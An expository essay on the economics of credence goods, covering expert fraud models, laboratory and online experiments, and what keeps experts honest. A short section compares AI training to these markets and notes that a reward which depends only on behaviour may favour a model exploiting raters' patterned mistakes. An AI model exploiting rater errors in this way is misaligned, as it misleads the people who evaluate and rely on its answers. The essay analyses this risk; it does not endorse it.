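# Intrinsically honest experts and the limits of incentive-only models of fraud

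## Expert fraud and the assumption of pure self-interest

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even after buying it, whether it was what he needed. Car repairs are the standard example, and others include medical treatment, legal advice and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. The seller is an expert who diagnoses the problem and then sells the remedy, and the customer relies on her for both. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending the economist Phillip Nelson's distinction between search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, which he can judge after drinking it.

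Most economic research on these markets is about fraud, and most of it explains fraud by incentives. In an incentive-only model, experts care only about their own material payoff, so they treat customers well only when prices or rules make cheating unprofitable. An honest expert treats and charges customers correctly even when cheating would be profitable and go unpunished. Incentive-only models leave out such experts but still explain a surprising amount.

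### Cheating a car owner

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a broken cooler. The repair may take only a new gasket or it may take a whole new cooler, and the owner doesn't know which. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. For example, the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the car runs for a few days before leaking again. Overtreatment is the opposite. The mechanic installs a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough, so the car works but the extra part and labour are wasted. Overcharging means fitting the gasket the car needs but billing for a new cooler. At first this only moves money from the customer to the expert, but it can do wider damage later if customers who fear being overcharged put off repairs or stop coming.

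Only undertreatment is evident from the result, because the car breaks down. If the car runs, the owner cannot tell whether the repair was correct or excessive, and if he did not see the work, he also cannot tell whether he was billed for an expensive repair but given a cheap one.

Verifiability and liability can each help the customer. Verifiability means that the customer can see which treatment he received, which makes overcharging impossible. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. Liability means that the expert must solve the customer's problem, which makes undertreatment impossible. Warranties come close to this. Neither check directly rules out overtreatment. The old cooler in the trunk proves that the mechanic removed it, but only an owner who knows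 something about coolers can tell whether it needed replacing.

Both checks are weaker in a real garage than in a model. As Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a dishonest mechanic can show the customer a part from another car. And a car that fails weeks after a repair may have failed for an unrelated reason or because its owner neglected it.

The checks also determine which fraud is worth committing. A mechanic whose customer cannot see her work has no reason to overtreat, since she can bill for a new cooler without paying to fit one. Overtreatment becomes tempting when the customer can check what she installed and a new cooler earns her more than a gasket.

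There is plenty of evidence of problems in these markets. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation estimate that about half of US car repairs are unnecessary, and a field experiment by Schneider (2012) in which undercover customers got a similar result. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. An unnecessary repair can result from a bad diagnosis or a greedy mechanic, and counting such repairs does not separate the two. The surgical figures are harder to explain by error alone, because it is not obvious why surgeons would make fewer mistakes with patients who could notice them.

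### The game and its numbers

Before 2006, economists' models of credence goods gave conflicting results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that one simple model could reproduce most of these results by varying which checks were in force and a few other conditions. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) then turned this model into a laboratory game with specific numbers.

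The expert moves first and posts two prices, a low one for the cheap treatment and a high one for the expensive treatment, in whole points from 1 to 11. The customer sees the prices but does not know which treatment he needs. If he declines to trade, each side gets 1.6 points. If he accepts, he needs the expensive treatment with probability h = 0.5, and the expert learns which one he needs but he does not. She then provides either the cheap treatment, which costs her 2 points, or the expensive one, which costs her 6, and charges one of her two posted prices. A solved problem is worth v = 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Diagnosis is free and always accurate. In the basic version, the computer reshuffles the pairs after every round and customers cannot identify the expert they face, so no expert can build a reputation for honesty.

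Correct treatment costs 4 points on average and produces 10, so an honest trade creates 6 points for the pair. If they don't trade, they get 3.2 in total. Whether they gain the extra 2.8 points depends on what the customer expects the expert to do.

### What selfish experts do

Take the game without checks first. Whatever the customer needs, a selfish expert earns most by giving the cheap treatment and charging the high price. Call that price p. Her profit is p − 2, against p − 6 if she does the expensive work. The customer can figure this out. Half the time the cheap treatment will happen to be enough and he will get his 10, the other half he will get nothing, and he pays p in both cases. So trading is worth 0.5 × 10 − p, or 5 − p, to him. He accepts only if this is at least 1.6, which means a high price of at most 3.4. But at 3.4 the expert earns 1.4, less than the 1.6 she gets for doing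 nothing. No price suits both of them, and nobody trades. (With whole-number prices the customer's limit is 3 and her profit is 1, which only makes things worse.)

The collapse is partly due to the numbers Dulleck and colleagues chose. To get the sharpest contrast to test, they picked numbers that would make the market break down without checks and work perfectly with them. If staying out had been worth only 1 point to each side, a high price of 4 would have left the customer with 1 and the expert with 2, so they would have traded. But every customer who needed the expensive treatment would have been left with his problem unsolved. The more general prediction is that without checks, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price.

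Now add verifiability. The expert has to charge for the treatment she actually gave, so her choice depends on her markups, meaning price minus cost. If the expensive treatment carries the larger markup she will provide it to everybody, and if the cheap one does, everybody gets that. The customer can read this off the posted prices before he commits himself, and what he will pay depends on it:

- Under prices that favour the cheap treatment, he expects to be cured half the time and will pay at most 3. The expert earns 1.
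- Under prices that favour the expensive treatment, he is sure of a cure and will pay up to 8. The expert earns 2.
- Under equal-markup prices, which give the expert the same profit whichever treatment she provides, she gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. If the customer therefore expects correct treatment, he will accept prices as high as 6 and 10. He pays 8 on average and keeps 2, while the expert earns 4 in either case.

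So even a selfish expert posts the prices (6, 10), and the customer gets the treatment he needs. Customers pay more when the prices remove the temptation to cheat, and the expert keeps the difference.

Liability produces the same payoffs for a different reason. The expert must now solve the problem, so she picks the cheapest treatment that works and charges the high price for it. The customer expects this, is sure of his 10 points, and accepts a high price of up to 8. Her costs average 4, so she again earns 4 and he again keeps 2. He in effect pays a flat fee, though she may technically be overcharging if she has posted a lower price that she never uses.

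| Checks in force | Posted prices (low, high) | Selfish expert's conduct | Expert's average payoff | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No acceptable pair | No trade | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability | (any, 8) | Treats correctly, charges the high price | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | (6, 10) | Treats and charges correctly | 4 | 2 |
| Both | (6, 10), (7, 9) or (8, 8) | Treats and charges correctly | 4 | 2 |

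Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove the general version of this result for markets in which customers are all alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them. The second condition matters most for the flat fee, under which easy cases subsidise hard ones. If a second opinion is cheap, a rival can lure away the easy cases by offering only the cheap treatment at a lower price. Where both conditions hold, customers' ignorance is not enough to produce fraud, and either check alone is enough to prevent it.

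### Two assumptions about motive

The derivation assumes that an expert maximises her own money. It also makes a less obvious assumption about what she does when all her options pay her the same.

At prices of 6 and 10, the expert earns 4 points whichever treatment she sells, so her own payoff gives her no reason to treat the customer correctly or incorrectly. The customer's payoff does depend on her choice. If he needs the expensive treatment, he breaks even when he gets it and loses 6 when he gets the cheap one. If he needs the cheap treatment, he gains 4 when he gets it and nothing when she sells him the expensive one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert provides the appropriate treatment and that everybody in the market knows she will. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2015), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*,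 find the same two assumptions in almost all of the theory on designing contracts and institutions for markets with unequal information.

Suppose instead that an indifferent expert tosses a coin to choose the treatment. At (6, 10) the customer would now lose half a point on average, so he would stay away. The expert would then do best to post prices that favour the expensive treatment and sell it to everyone at 8. Each side would get 2 points, for a total of 4 instead of 6. Verifiability would still keep the market from collapsing, but half of all customers would get a treatment they did not need.

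Dulleck and Kerschbamer offer a reasonable defence of their assumption, noting that slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect, provided it was too weak to outweigh money. They acknowledge that without the assumption other equilibria exist, in which customers avoid certain equal-markup prices because they believe that experts who post them will mistreat people on purpose, but they dismiss these as implausible. That seems right if experts' motives besides greed always favour the customer, but it fails if some experts would rather see the customer do worse, as Kerschbamer and colleagues argue.

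A theory of selfish experts has to assume a little decency only when verifiability is the sole check. Under liability alone, an expert must solve the problem and collects the same price whichever treatment she provides, so she strictly prefers the cheapest one that works. With both liability and verifiability, she can post prices of 7 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, which earn her 5 and 3 respectively. She then earns more by not overtreating, and liability stops her from undertreating.

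In the market without checks, the expert is not indifferent. By giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one, she saves 4 points and he loses 10. The prediction for this market holds only if practically no expert would give up the 4 points and customers are sure of that. In the laboratory, the market without checks had more trade than predicted, and the market with verifiability had less.

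### The parallel with AI models

The training of AI models has a similar structure. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to prompts, which are users' questions or instructions. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the kinds that score well become more likely. The score is called the reward. Here the model is the expert, the person rating its answer is the customer, and the reward is the price. A rater who cannot check an answer has to go by how good it looks, much as the car owner has to go by whether the car runs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that a reward that depends only on behaviour cannot directly pick out the answers that the model believes to be true. Honesty may still be the model's best policy if the raters' mistakes are random,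 but if they follow a pattern that the model can learn, the reward may favour exploiting it.

The parallel is loose in places. The model is not paid, has no costs to cover, and cannot turn the rater away and take 1.6 points instead. The rater need not be a person, since some developers use other AI models to score answers against a checklist (*AI Deception*, 2025). The largest difference is that a reward changes the model's dispositions, whereas a price gives a mechanic a reason to act one way or another but, the economists assume, leaves her character unchanged. The developers may not know which dispositions they have produced. According to Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, many different "motivations" can lead a model to perform well on a task. Similarly, in the credence-goods game at prices of 6 and 10, an honest expert and a selfish one who breaks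 ties in the customer's favour treat every customer the same way.

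## How many experts stay honest when cheating pays

Honest and selfish experts behave differently only when cheating pays, so the game without checks is a good way to identify the honest ones. Whatever prices she has posted, an expert in that game saves 4 points by giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one, and she can charge him the high price either way. Researchers have put several hundred people in this or a similar position. In one experiment about a quarter of the experts always gave the right treatment, and in another about 70% cheated nobody.

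### Students over sixteen periods

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 undergraduates and divided them among 16 versions of the game. The versions differed in whether liability or verifiability applied, whether experts competed for customers, and whether customers could recognise an expert they had met before. Participants had to answer control questions correctly before playing. They were then placed in groups of four experts and four customers and kept their roles for 16 periods, with the computer randomly re-pairing them after each period. In the version without checks, an expert gained four points, worth one euro, each time she undertreated a customer. Sessions paid 14 euros on average.

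The most basic version, with 48 experts and 48 customers, had no checks, no competition and no way to recognise an expert. The incentive-only model predicts no trade, but customers traded 45% of the time. Of those who traded and needed the expensive treatment, 53% got the cheap one. When experts who had posted two different prices correctly gave the cheap treatment, they charged the higher price 88% of the time. Overtreatment was rare, at 6%, as the model predicts.

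As a result, customers averaged 1 point per period, when they could have had 1.6 by never trading. They slowly became warier. Across the versions with neither liability nor competition, customers traded 57% of the time in the period after an expert had solved their problem, and 32% of the time in the period after an expert had undertreated them.

Experts varied widely around these averages. Thirteen of the 48 gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price every time. At the other extreme, 27% gave every customer the treatment he needed in all 16 periods. *The Good, the Bad and the Naive* (Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) rounds this up to "almost 30%".

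The 27% had far fewer than 16 chances to undertreat. With trade at 45%, an expert had about seven customers over the 16 periods, and only half of them needed the expensive treatment, so she could have undertreated three or four times. A few experts may look honest only because they never had the chance, but if trade was spread evenly, this would apply to only about one in fifty.

The bigger problem is that the figure covers treatment but not billing. Suppose the 27% had a proportional share of the trade. If they had also charged every customer correctly, the overcharging rate could not have exceeded 73%. It was 88%, so they must have inflated more than half of their bills for cheap treatments. Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues build this pattern into their model, in which a "good" expert always solves the customer's problem and always charges the high price. Such an expert cares about her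 customers in some way but isn't honest in the sense used here, which also requires correct charging. So the honest share among these students was at most 27% and probably a good deal lower.

Here are the four versions that had neither liability nor recognisable experts:

| | No checks | Verifiability | No checks, experts compete | Verifiability, experts compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
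| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 79% | Impossible |

Verifiability on its own did not make experts treat customers better, even though it left them less to gain from cheating. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an expert gains 4 points by undertreating a customer without verifiability but only 2 with it, because she can no longer charge 8 for the cheap treatment. Yet 16% of experts treated everyone correctly with verifiability, compared with 27% without it.

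Competition brought in more customers by lowering prices. Without checks, the average high price in a completed trade fell from 7.28 to 5.73. Because the expensive treatment costs 6, many experts could provide it only at a loss.

### Single decisions online

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, kept the same treatment costs and customer payoffs but got a very different result. The paper is mainly about language models acting as experts, but for comparison it includes a market in which people play both experts and customers. Erlei recruited about 300 US residents through the online platform Connect to play the expert. Four experts competed for four customers, and an expert no customer chose earned nothing. Each expert played once under each of three sets of rules (no checks, verifiability and liability), with a different group each time and no feedback in between.

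Experts posted their prices and then decided how they would treat and bill each of the four customers, knowing what each one needed. They made these decisions before any customer had chosen an expert. A decision took effect only if that customer came to the expert, and it then determined what both of them earned.

The overcharging rate was only 15 to 20%, compared with 79% among the competing students. Each expert made decisions for four customers, so this rate understates the share who cheated at least once, which Erlei puts at roughly 30%. The other 70% meant to treat and charge all four customers correctly, which is a stricter standard than the one the 27% of students met. Without checks, about 65% of customers approached an expert.

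*Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021, preliminary draft) also found little cheating online, in a somewhat different game. In it, 297 experts advised customers who could either buy the expert's service or do the job themselves. An expert earned 1 point if a customer consulted her and 3 if he also bought the service. A customer with a small problem ended up with 19 points if he did the job himself and 11 if he bought the service. If he followed dishonest advice, the expert therefore gained 2 points and he lost 8. When experts knew each customer's problem for certain and customers couldn't rate them, 19.6% of experts gave dishonest advice.

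In another version, the expert's test was right only three times out of four, so a customer who bought the service and didn't need it could no longer tell whether the expert had lied or the test had been wrong. Schniter and colleagues expected this excuse to increase dishonesty, but only 12% of experts were dishonest. With about 50 experts in each version, that is roughly six dishonest people compared with ten, and the difference is not statistically significant. The result doesn't establish that uncertainty makes people more honest, but it is evidence against a large increase in lying.

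Customers seem to have allowed for honest mistakes. In the versions with ratings, when the diagnosis was certain, most customers who had followed bad advice rated the expert "unsatisfied". When the test was unreliable, the most common rating from such customers was "satisfied".

Measuring fraud from results alone has the same difficulty. If a test is wrong a quarter of the time, a market of entirely honest experts would still tell 25% of customers with small problems to buy. If 12% of experts always said "buy" and the rest were honest, the figure would rise to 34%. An auditor who counted all of that bad advice as fraud would be mistaken about most of it, because most of it would come from test errors. In these experiments, the researchers could see what the expert knew when she chose, which is usually impossible in a real garage.

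### Why the shares differ

Treatment costs and customers' payoffs were the same in Erlei's market and the students' game, so they can't explain the gap between 70% and 27%. Competition probably doesn't explain it either, because Erlei's experts also competed, and competition had no clear effect on undertreatment among the students. Undertreatment was higher with competition in the market without checks but lower with competition under verifiability.

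Prices don't explain much either, since Erlei's experts overcharged less than the students even though they had more to gain from it. The three most common price pairs in Erlei's market without checks were (4, 8), (3, 7) and (2, 6), which made up 47% of the total. Overcharging at any of these pairs gained the expert 4 points, twice as much as at the students' favourite pair of (6, 8). Among the students, a wider gap between the two prices went with more overcharging. When the high price was 8, they overcharged 75% of the time if the low price was 7 and 100% of the time if it was 3.

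Price levels may explain some of the difference from the competing students, who often sold the expensive treatment below cost. At Erlei's three most common price pairs, an honest expert at least broke even. But the students who did not compete charged enough to cover their costs, yet still undertreated about half of the customers who needed the expensive treatment.

Another possibility is that the students started out honest and learned to cheat. Overcharging in the basic version did rise over the 16 periods, but a rate that averages 88% can't have been near 20% for long. Undertreatment became somewhat more likely with experience across all the versions together, but it showed no clear trend in the basic version, so most of it was there from early on. Learning probably explains a small part of the gap. Dulleck and colleagues' data cannot show whether students would have behaved differently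 if they had known they would play only once.

Deciding in advance could matter more. A student who undertreated a customer had him on her screen and was certain to gain 4 points. Erlei's experts decided about customers who would probably go elsewhere. About 65% of customers approached one of four experts, so a given customer had about a one-in-six chance of choosing a particular expert. Being honest with him therefore meant giving up about 0.65 points on average instead of 4. The expected harm to the customer shrinks in the same proportion, so an expert who simply weighs her gain against his loss should make the same choice in both cases. But an expert who likes to think of herself as honest gets that satisfaction whether or not he turns up, while giving up only about a sixth as much on average.

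Erlei's 70% also covers only people who passed the comprehension questions. Participants had two attempts at four questions, some involving calculations, and around 60% of those who started the expert and customer surveys did not get through. If all the missing experts would have cheated somebody, the honest share among all who started would be 0.4 × 70%, or 28%, almost the same as the students' 27%. If all of them would have been honest, it would be 88%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the 70% depends on who was left. Dulleck and colleagues screened more lightly, inviting four more people than they needed to each session and sending home the last four to finish the questions.

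In Schniter and colleagues' experiment, participants also had to pass a quiz, but they could try as often as they liked. Experts also decided in advance, but for three customers they were certain to get. About 80% of the experts gave honest advice, which weakly suggests that a high honest share requires neither strict screening nor a small chance of getting a customer. The kind of evidence is limited because there was less to gain from lying in this game. In the version with certain diagnosis and no ratings, dishonest experts made about 1.8 points per round and honest ones about 1.6.

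The participants may also have been different. Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2014), in *Car mechanics in the lab*, studied people from one of the standard credence-goods trades. According to Schniter and colleagues' summary of the study, students training to be car mechanics were more dishonest than ordinary undergraduates. So the honest share depends on who plays, and people who sell repairs may not be as honest as the volunteers in other experiments. The comparison doesn't show whether the trade attracts less honest people, teaches them to behave that way, or makes them treat the game as business.

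The evidence goes against competition and price gaps as explanations and leaves a limited role for learning. Both online studies recruited participants online and had them decide once and in advance, so the evidence can't separate the effects of these two features. A study that separated them would have to give students Erlei's single decisions, or have online participants play 16 periods with customers who were already there.

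### From correct treatment to honesty

An expert who treats a customer correctly may be honest, but she may also be protecting her reputation, misunderstanding the game or responding to prices that make correct treatment profitable. Some experiments rule out these alternative explanations better than others.

In Erlei's design, experts could not build a reputation among customers, because nobody met the same group twice and customers chose before they saw any results. In the students' game, experts could have had a selfish reason to be honest. Customers could not identify experts, but each group had only four experts, so an expert had a one-in-four chance of meeting the same customer again in the next period. If she had undertreated him, he might refuse to trade with anybody, including her.

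A rough calculation suggests that the risk of losing later trades was too weak a reason to be honest. Undertreatment was associated with a fall in the customer's chance of trading in the next period from 57% to 32%, or 25 percentage points. If he refused to trade, there was a one-in-four chance that he would be refusing the expert who had cheated him. A trade was worth about 3.5 points more to a cheating expert than no trade, so her expected loss in the next period was about 0.2 points. Even if she cheated him in the first period and his chance of trading stayed that low for the other 15, she would expect to lose about 3.3 points, less than the 4 she gained by cheating. When Dulleck and colleagues let customers recognise individual experts, undertreatment was 56%, no lower than the 53% without recognition.

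In all of the designs, the researcher can see the expert's choices, even when the players are anonymous to each other. People may behave well because someone is recording what they do. Online participants also have a practical reason to behave well, because the platforms keep approval ratings. For one of his other experiments, Erlei admitted only customers with a rating of at least 90%.

Confused experts clicking at random can't explain an honest share of 70%. In Erlei's market without checks, an expert who picked treatments and prices at random would have had a one-in-four chance of being honest with any given customer and a 1-in-256 chance of being honest with all four. It is harder to rule out experts who assumed that they had to match the treatment to the problem and the price to the treatment. They would look perfectly honest without ever having noticed that they could cheat. Erlei's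 comprehension questions were meant to ensure that people understood the whole game, so his strict screening makes this explanation less likely, although it also makes his sample less representative.

In the study by Schniter and colleagues, just under 5% of experts told a customer with a large problem to do the job himself, which hurts both the customer and the expert. Most experts were evidently paying attention. But someone who had not noticed that lying pays would also pass this test, because honest advice is the right answer to it.

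Prices are the only alternative explanation for correct treatment that depends on the market's rules. In the market without checks, no pair of prices makes correct treatment more profitable than undertreatment. Under verifiability, equal-markup prices remove the gain from cheating, and about half of Erlei's experts posted them. Correct treatment cost these experts nothing, so it is weak evidence of honesty. The best evidence comes from the markets without checks, particularly from how experts treated customers who needed the expensive treatment.

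If the expert treats and charges correctly, the students' favourite pair of prices, (6, 8), splits the gains equally, with 4 points each when the customer needs the cheap treatment and 2 each when he needs the expensive one. Experts who posted these "fair" prices gave the right treatment unusually often, although those prices gave them no financial reason to. Perhaps posting a fair price puts people in the mood to behave fairly, in which case their conduct might change with the price.

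In their 2012 paper, Dulleck and colleagues tested this by taking two versions of the original experiment, in which experts chose their prices, and adding two in which a computer set prices at random. Customers were more likely to get the right treatment at fair prices when experts chose the prices, but not when the computer did. The link also disappeared when the researchers compared each expert only with herself, which removes any lasting differences between people. Experts who posted fair prices were therefore more likely to be people who would have treated their customers well anyway, and the prices themselves did not cause the better treatment.

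## The motives that keep experts honest

An expert who gives up money to treat a customer correctly may care about the customer's welfare or may dislike cheating in itself. These motives often, but not always, lead to the same conduct. In the students' market without checks, experts correctly treated about half of the customers who needed the expensive treatment, but overcharged most of those who needed the cheap one. Many of them seem to have minded leaving a customer's problem unfixed more than overcharging him.

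### Caring about the customer

Suppose an expert maximises her own payoff plus α times the customer's payoff. If α is 0, she is selfish, and if α is 1, she values the customer's payoff as much as her own.

When a customer in the market without checks needs the expensive treatment, treating him correctly costs the expert 4 points and is worth 10 points to him. She therefore treats him correctly if 10α is more than 4, that is, if α is above 0.4.

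When a customer needs the cheap treatment and the posted prices are 6 and 8, an expert who charges him 8 instead of 6 gains 2 points and he loses 2. She refrains out of concern for his payoff only if 2α is more than 2, so α has to be above 1, which means she cares more about a stranger's money than her own. This threshold doesn't depend on the prices, because overcharging always moves money from him to her one for one.

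An expert with α between 0.4 and 1 therefore gives every customer the treatment he needs but charges them all the high price. The "good" experts in the 2012 model by Dulleck and colleagues do the same. Customers who knew they had such experts would do as well as under liability, and the market would work perfectly even though the experts did not bill honestly.

An expert's moral aversion to treating customers badly has the same effect. *Verifiability in Markets for Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) subtracts a fixed amount from an expert's utility whenever she undertreats and another whenever she overtreats. Without checks, she treats a customer correctly if the deduction for undertreating is larger than the 4 points she would save by doing it. The model subtracts nothing for overcharging, so she always overcharges.

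### Wanting equal shares

Inequality aversion can stop some overcharging, but only at certain prices. Dulleck and colleagues use a formula from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). It starts with the expert's own payoff and subtracts *a* for every point she is behind the customer, or *b* for every point she is ahead. People mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *a* is at least as large as *b*. *b* is also below 1, so nobody would give up a point of her own just to shrink her lead by a point.

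At prices of 6 and 8, an expert who gives the cheap treatment and charges correctly earns 4 points, and so does the customer. If she overcharges, she earns 6 and he earns 2, which is worth 6 − 4*b* to her, so she charges correctly if *b* is above 0.5. At prices of 4 and 8, charging correctly gives her 2 points and him 6, and overcharging swaps the two payoffs. She always overcharges at these prices because the gap is 4 points either way and she would rather have the larger payoff.

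A lying cost is the disutility a person feels from making a false statement, whatever its consequences. If an expert regards an inflated bill as a lie and her lying cost is *k* points, she charges correctly whenever *k* is larger than the gap between the two prices, regardless of whether she or the customer earns more.

| Posted prices | Expert's and customer's payoffs, correct bill | Payoffs, inflated bill | Altruist charges correctly if | Inequality-averse expert charges correctly if | Expert with a lying cost charges correctly if |
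|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 | α > 1 | *b* > 0.5 | *k* > 2 |
| (4, 8) | 2 and 6 | 6 and 2 | α > 1 | Never | *k* > 4 |

The students overcharged more when the gap between the two prices was wider, which fits either inequality aversion or small lying costs. An inequality-averse expert, or one with a lying cost of 2 points, might charge correctly at prices of (7, 8) but not at (3, 8).

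The honest billing of Erlei's online experts is harder to explain by inequality aversion. At their three most common price pairs, (4, 8), (3, 7) and (2, 6), an expert who charges correctly for the cheap treatment earns 2, 1 or 0 points, while the customer earns 6, 7 or 8. An inequality-averse expert who thinks about one customer at a time would therefore overcharge. Experts posted these pairs almost half the time, yet the overcharging rate across all prices was at most 20%. Even if all the overcharging had happened at these prices, more than half of the bills at these prices would have been correct. The most likely motive is therefore a dislike of lying or cheating, unless many experts assumed that they had to charge for the treatment they gave.

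### Sorting experts by their choices

Kerschbamer and colleagues designed an experiment to find out what motivates experts. In it, 64 experts and 64 customers played 16 periods of the game with verifiability, so nobody could overcharge. The computer always set the high price at 8, and set the low price at a whole number from 3 to 7 in one version and from 4 to 7 in the other.

A high price of 8 means that the expensive treatment always leaves the expert and the customer with 2 points each. If the low price is 4, the cheap treatment also earns the expert 2 points. So at (4, 8) she has no money at stake, and her choice affects only the customer:

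- A customer who needs the cheap treatment ends up with 6 points if he gets it and 2 if he gets the expensive one.
- A customer who needs the expensive treatment ends up with 2 points if he gets it and loses 4 if he gets the cheap one.

An efficiency-loving expert prefers the larger total payoff, so she treats both customers correctly. An inequality-averse expert gives both the expensive treatment, because that leaves everyone with 2 points. A spiteful expert wants customers to have less, so she gives each the wrong treatment. The experimenters also allowed for an inequality-loving expert, who likes a gap in either direction and gives both customers the cheap treatment. A selfish expert might do any of these things.

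The other prices test whether an expert will give up points to act on her preference. At (5, 8) she earns 3 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one, so when she gives a customer the expensive treatment he needs, she gives up 1 point to save him 7. At (3, 8) the cheap treatment earns her only 1 point, so she gives up a point to avoid overtreating a customer with a small problem.

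This method requires three assumptions about the expert's preferences, but no formula for her utility. First, she prefers more money for herself if the customer's payoff stays the same. Second, whether she wants him to have more or less depends only on which of them is ahead. Third, she cares more about a change in her own payoff than about an equal change in his. Taken literally, the third assumption means that experts of every type would overcharge if they could. The experiment couldn't test this, because verifiability made overcharging impossible.

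The assumptions can also be used to check whether an expert's choices make sense. If she gives a customer the cheap treatment when it earns her 2 points, she should also give it to a customer with the same need when it earns her more. If she gives the expensive treatment at (4, 8), she should also give it at (3, 8), where the cheap one earns her less. Of the 64 experts, 45 followed this pattern in all 16 periods and 56 did so in the last 12. Kerschbamer and colleagues classified 53 of these 56, leaving out three who had served too few customers.

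| Type | Gives a customer who needs the cheap treatment | Gives a customer who needs the expensive treatment | Experts who kept to this at a cost | Experts who did so only when it was free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-loving | Cheap | Expensive | 13 (24.5%) | 13 (24.5%) |
| Inequality-averse | Expensive | Expensive | 10 (18.9%) | 3 (5.7%) |
| Spiteful | Expensive | Cheap | 0 | 3 (5.7%) |
| Inequality-loving | Cheap | Cheap | 0 | 2 (3.8%) |
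| Selfish, no other preference | Either | Either | – | 9 (17.0%) |

Only 13 of the 53 experts fitted the standard theory: they chose whatever earned them the most, and treated customers correctly when the choice didn't affect their earnings. Another 17 also chose whatever earned them the most, but did not treat customers correctly when their earnings were the same either way. The remaining 23, or 43%, gave up some of their own money to change what the customer got.

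Experts who gave up money to follow their preferences didn't give up much. The efficiency-loving ones earned 2.37 points per trade and the inequality-averse ones earned 2.22, while everyone else averaged 2.48. Eight of the 53 experts made inconsistent choices in the first four periods, but none of them belonged to the group that gave up money. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that selfish experts needed time to work out what paid best, while the others knew from the start how they wanted to behave.

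The type names describe choices, and other motives could produce the same choices. An expert who gives everybody the expensive treatment may dislike inequality, or may want to be sure of solving the customer's problem and care little about waste. An expert who always treats customers correctly may be following a rule about doing the job properly, without thinking about the total payoff.

### How much a small profit matters

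These were the rates of bad treatment at each pair of prices in the last ten periods. Where there are two figures, each comes from one version of the experiment.

| Posted prices | Expert's gain from undertreating | Customer's loss from it | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 8) | −1 | 5 | 5% | 91% |
| (4, 8) | 0 | 6 | 10% and 24% | 33% and 53% |
| (5, 8) | 1 | 7 | 74% and 78% | 0% and 10% |
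| (6, 8) | 2 | 8 | 88% and 76% | 8% and 0% |
| (7, 8) | 3 | 9 | 82% and 64% | 0% and 0% |

One point of extra profit made undertreatment the usual outcome rather than the exception, and a second and third point made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the simple model of altruism, in which an expert needs an α of at least 0.14 to treat the customer correctly at (5, 8), 0.25 at (6, 8) and 0.33 at (7, 8). If α varied smoothly from person to person, undertreatment should rise with the low price. The figures look more like two groups of experts, one that takes any available profit and one that treats customers correctly even when it costs 3 points. But each rate comes from only about 20 customers, so the data could have missed a moderate rise.

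Results from the market without checks make the simple model look worse. There, an expert had to give up 4 points to treat a serious problem correctly, and 47% of customers who needed the expensive treatment got it. At (5, 8) she had to give up only 1 point, yet over all 16 periods 32% of such customers got it in one version and 41% in the other, according to the appendix to Kerschbamer and colleagues' working paper. An expert who will give up 4 points to save a customer from losing 10 should also give up 1 point to save him from losing 7.

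Part of the explanation may be that the computer set the prices. Dulleck and colleagues estimated that this lowered the rate of correct treatment by 7 percentage points, perhaps because people feel less responsible for a deal whose terms they didn't choose. Customers may also have found some of the better experts when experts set their own prices. They were 20 percentage points more likely to accept the "fair" prices of 6 and 8 than other prices, and experts who posted those prices treated them correctly more often. If so, the 47% partly reflects which experts got the customers, as well as how much the average expert cared about them.

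### Why verifiability disappoints

Under equal-markup prices, experts can't earn more by giving the wrong treatment, but Kerschbamer and colleagues argue that experts can also hurt a customer on purpose without losing money.

At prices of 6 and 10, a spiteful expert can give every customer the wrong treatment and still earn her usual 4 points. Customers who need the cheap treatment gain nothing, and those who need the expensive one lose 6 points. Her customers lose 3 points on average, while customers of an expert who always gives the right treatment gain 2.

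Customers can't tell which kind of expert they have, so a few spiteful ones can keep them out of the market. If a share *s* of experts is spiteful and the rest treat customers correctly, a customer who enters can expect 2(1 − *s*) − 3*s* = 2 − 5*s* points. He gets 1.6 points by staying out, so he should stay out if *s* is above 8%.

Three experts in the experiment, or 5.7%, were spiteful, which is just under this limit. But the two inequality-loving experts would also give everyone the wrong treatment at (6, 10), because that leaves the customer further behind. These five experts make up 9.4% of the group, and with them the customer's expected payoff falls to about 1.5. If the nine selfish experts with no other preference chose at random, it would fall further, to 1.1. Inequality-averse experts would do no harm at these prices, because they are never behind the customer and so have no reason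 to overtreat him.

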